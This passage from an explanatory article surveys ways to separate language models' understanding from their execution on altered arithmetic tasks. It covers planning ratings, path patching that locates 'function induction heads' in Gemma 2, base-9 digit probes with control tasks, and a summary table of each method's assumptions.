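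The researchers also used o4-mini to rate other models' written reasoning from 1 to 5, separately for planning and execution. Larger Qwen2.5 models executed calculations more accurately but did not plan better. The 7-billion-parameter model got higher planning ratings than the 32-billion-parameter model on three of the four kinds of program. After reinforcement learning, the smaller models got the highest planning ratings, and calculation errors became a major cause of failure on the harder programs.

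These ratings come close to separating understanding from execution, but they depend on what counts as a good plan. Vashishtha and colleagues list trying every possible hidden value as a typical failure, although this is a sound method when there are only seven possible values. A low planning rating may therefore mean only that the model used a different method.

Researchers could use the same pairing in base 9 by printing digit sums such as 7+5=13 beside the problem 47+35. If accuracy then rose to the base-10 level, the model had probably been getting those sums wrong. But the sums also show how base 9 works, so printing them could improve understanding as well as execution.

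### Finding the altered step inside a model

Researchers can examine the internal calculations of open models directly. Ye and colleagues studied a task in which every sum is one too high, so after the examples 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, the model should answer 7 to 3+3. All six models they tested learned this from examples, and the newer ones were nearly perfect after eight.

The researchers then looked for the parts of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that add the extra 1. They gave the model two prompts that differed only in whether the example sums were correct or 1 too high. They copied the internal values of selected parts from the run with correct sums into the run with altered sums and checked whether the answer moved from 7 back toward 6. This technique, called path patching, can show which parts affect the answer and through which connections.

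Let $F$ be the model's score for 6 minus its score for 7. The effect of a replacement is then

$$r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{altered}}}{F_{\text{altered}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

An $r$ of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, while −100% means that the model went all the way back to ordinary addition.

Three groups of attention heads had the largest effect. An attention head is a part of the model that moves information from one position in the text to another. The first group seems to detect that the printed answer in each example differs from the expected one. The second carries this difference to the new sum, and the third helps produce the final answer. Ye and colleagues call the second group function induction heads because they carry over an operation, "add 1", instead of a particular number.

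Replacing the output of six such heads with their output from the ordinary run lowered accuracy on the altered sums from 86% to zero, and the model answered every sum as ordinary addition. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads had little effect. The model's ability to add is therefore at least partly separate from its ability to apply the altered condition.

The same heads also matter in base 8. The researchers gave 32 solved sums to Gemma without naming the base and tested it on three kinds of new sum, with 100 prompts for each kind.

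| Right-hand digits add up to | Example in base 8 | Gave the base-10 answer (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60+16=76 | 93 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 13+35=50 | 68 | 16 |
| 10 or more | 25+16=43 | 83 | 14 |

In the first row, the base-10 answer is also correct in base 8. In the other two rows, most errors are default answers. But Gemma also changed 7% of the answers in the first row, where no change was needed, so it had apparently picked up from the examples that answers sometimes differ from ordinary sums, but not when. In another 16% of cases in the second row, it corrected only the left-hand digit, which would give 58 for 13+35.

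When the researchers disabled the six heads, all 300 answers were base-10 sums. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model first adds in base 10 and then adjusts the result. If so, a model that has partly understood the condition may still give the default answer when the adjustment fails.

This result is a limited guide to comprehension checks. Wu and colleagues stated the base, but Gemma had to work it out from examples, so it could fail by inferring the wrong rule. Gemma also answered without a chain of thought, and a model that writes out each column may use a different method.

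### Does a probe find information or compute it?

Researchers often test what information a model represents by using a probe, a small program trained to predict something, such as a digit, from the model's internal values. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is probably present in some form.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models numbers up to 2,000 and used 1,800 of them for training and 200 for testing. For each digit $t$ in base $b$, the probe had to predict a point on a circle:

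$$\text{circle}_b(t) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right].$$

The probes map the digits in base 10 to evenly spaced points on a circle, so 9 lies next to 0. They recovered all the digits of a number in base 10 with 91% accuracy for Llama and 92% for Mistral, but with only 7% and 8% accuracy in base 9.

The base-9 probe's low score shows only that these models don't automatically convert every number to base 9, which the prompts didn't ask them to do. It doesn't show that they can't work in base 9. The probe was tested on recovering the digits of a converted number. For the ordinary number 27, the correct answer was 3 and 0, because twenty-seven is 30 in base 9. But to add the base-9 numbers 27 and 62, a model needs the digits as written, which are 2 and 7 for the first number, and the base-10 probe finds those.

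A probe that predicts the digit correctly may have read it from the model, or it may have learned to calculate it from other information. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to distinguish these two cases. They trained the same kind of probe to predict labels assigned to words at random. There is no reason for a language model to represent random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. A probe is more convincing if it does well on the real task and badly on the control.

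Levy and Geva use the other number bases for a similar purpose. Anyone who knows a number can calculate its digits in base 9. If the probes were powerful enough to do such calculations, they should have done well in base 9 too.

To test whether the models use these digits, Levy and Geva gave Llama problems such as 375+0 and altered its internal values to turn one digit into another, such as the 7 into a 2. Llama gave exactly the intended answer, here 325, in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on which digit they changed. About half of its answers were exact or close. An earlier method based on a number's overall size succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The digits therefore influence the answer, though the model may also store the number in other ways.

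A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. Vo and colleagues report that a simple probe could read the number of legs from a model's image-processing part with 95.3% accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues found that when two models answered correctly, they attended more to the parts they had to count. But artificially increasing this attention raised accuracy across 14 models by only 3.3 points, a small part of a 42-point gap, even with the best of 12 settings for each model.

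A probe for the stated base could succeed just by detecting the words "base 9" in the prompt, so researchers would also need to change the model's internal representation of the base and see whether the model's sum changed.

None of these methods can rule out that an altered task is harder for people too. Ruling this out requires a comparison with people, as in *CounterCount*. The table shows what each method can rule out if its assumptions hold.

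| Method | What it assumes | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Counting default answers | Slips rarely give the default answer, and models don't fall back on it when they can't do the task | That the model usually ignored the condition, if default answers are rare |
| Asking for a program | The model can write code and hasn't recalled a ready-made solution | That the model can't understand the condition, if the program works |
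| Ladder of checks | The steps differ only in the amount of work, and the default version requires the same work | That missing the condition at the start explains the whole gap, if the loss grows with each step |
| Low-computation alterations | Results for an easy alteration also apply to harder ones | That difficult calculations caused the failure |
| Scoring stages separately | A correct earlier answer gives the model everything it needs from that stage | That an earlier mistake caused a later failure |
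| Replacing internal values | The replaced parts affect the altered step and little else | That the condition had no effect inside the model, if the answer changes |
| Probes with controls | The probe reads the information instead of calculating it | That the information was missing from the model, if the probe succeeds |
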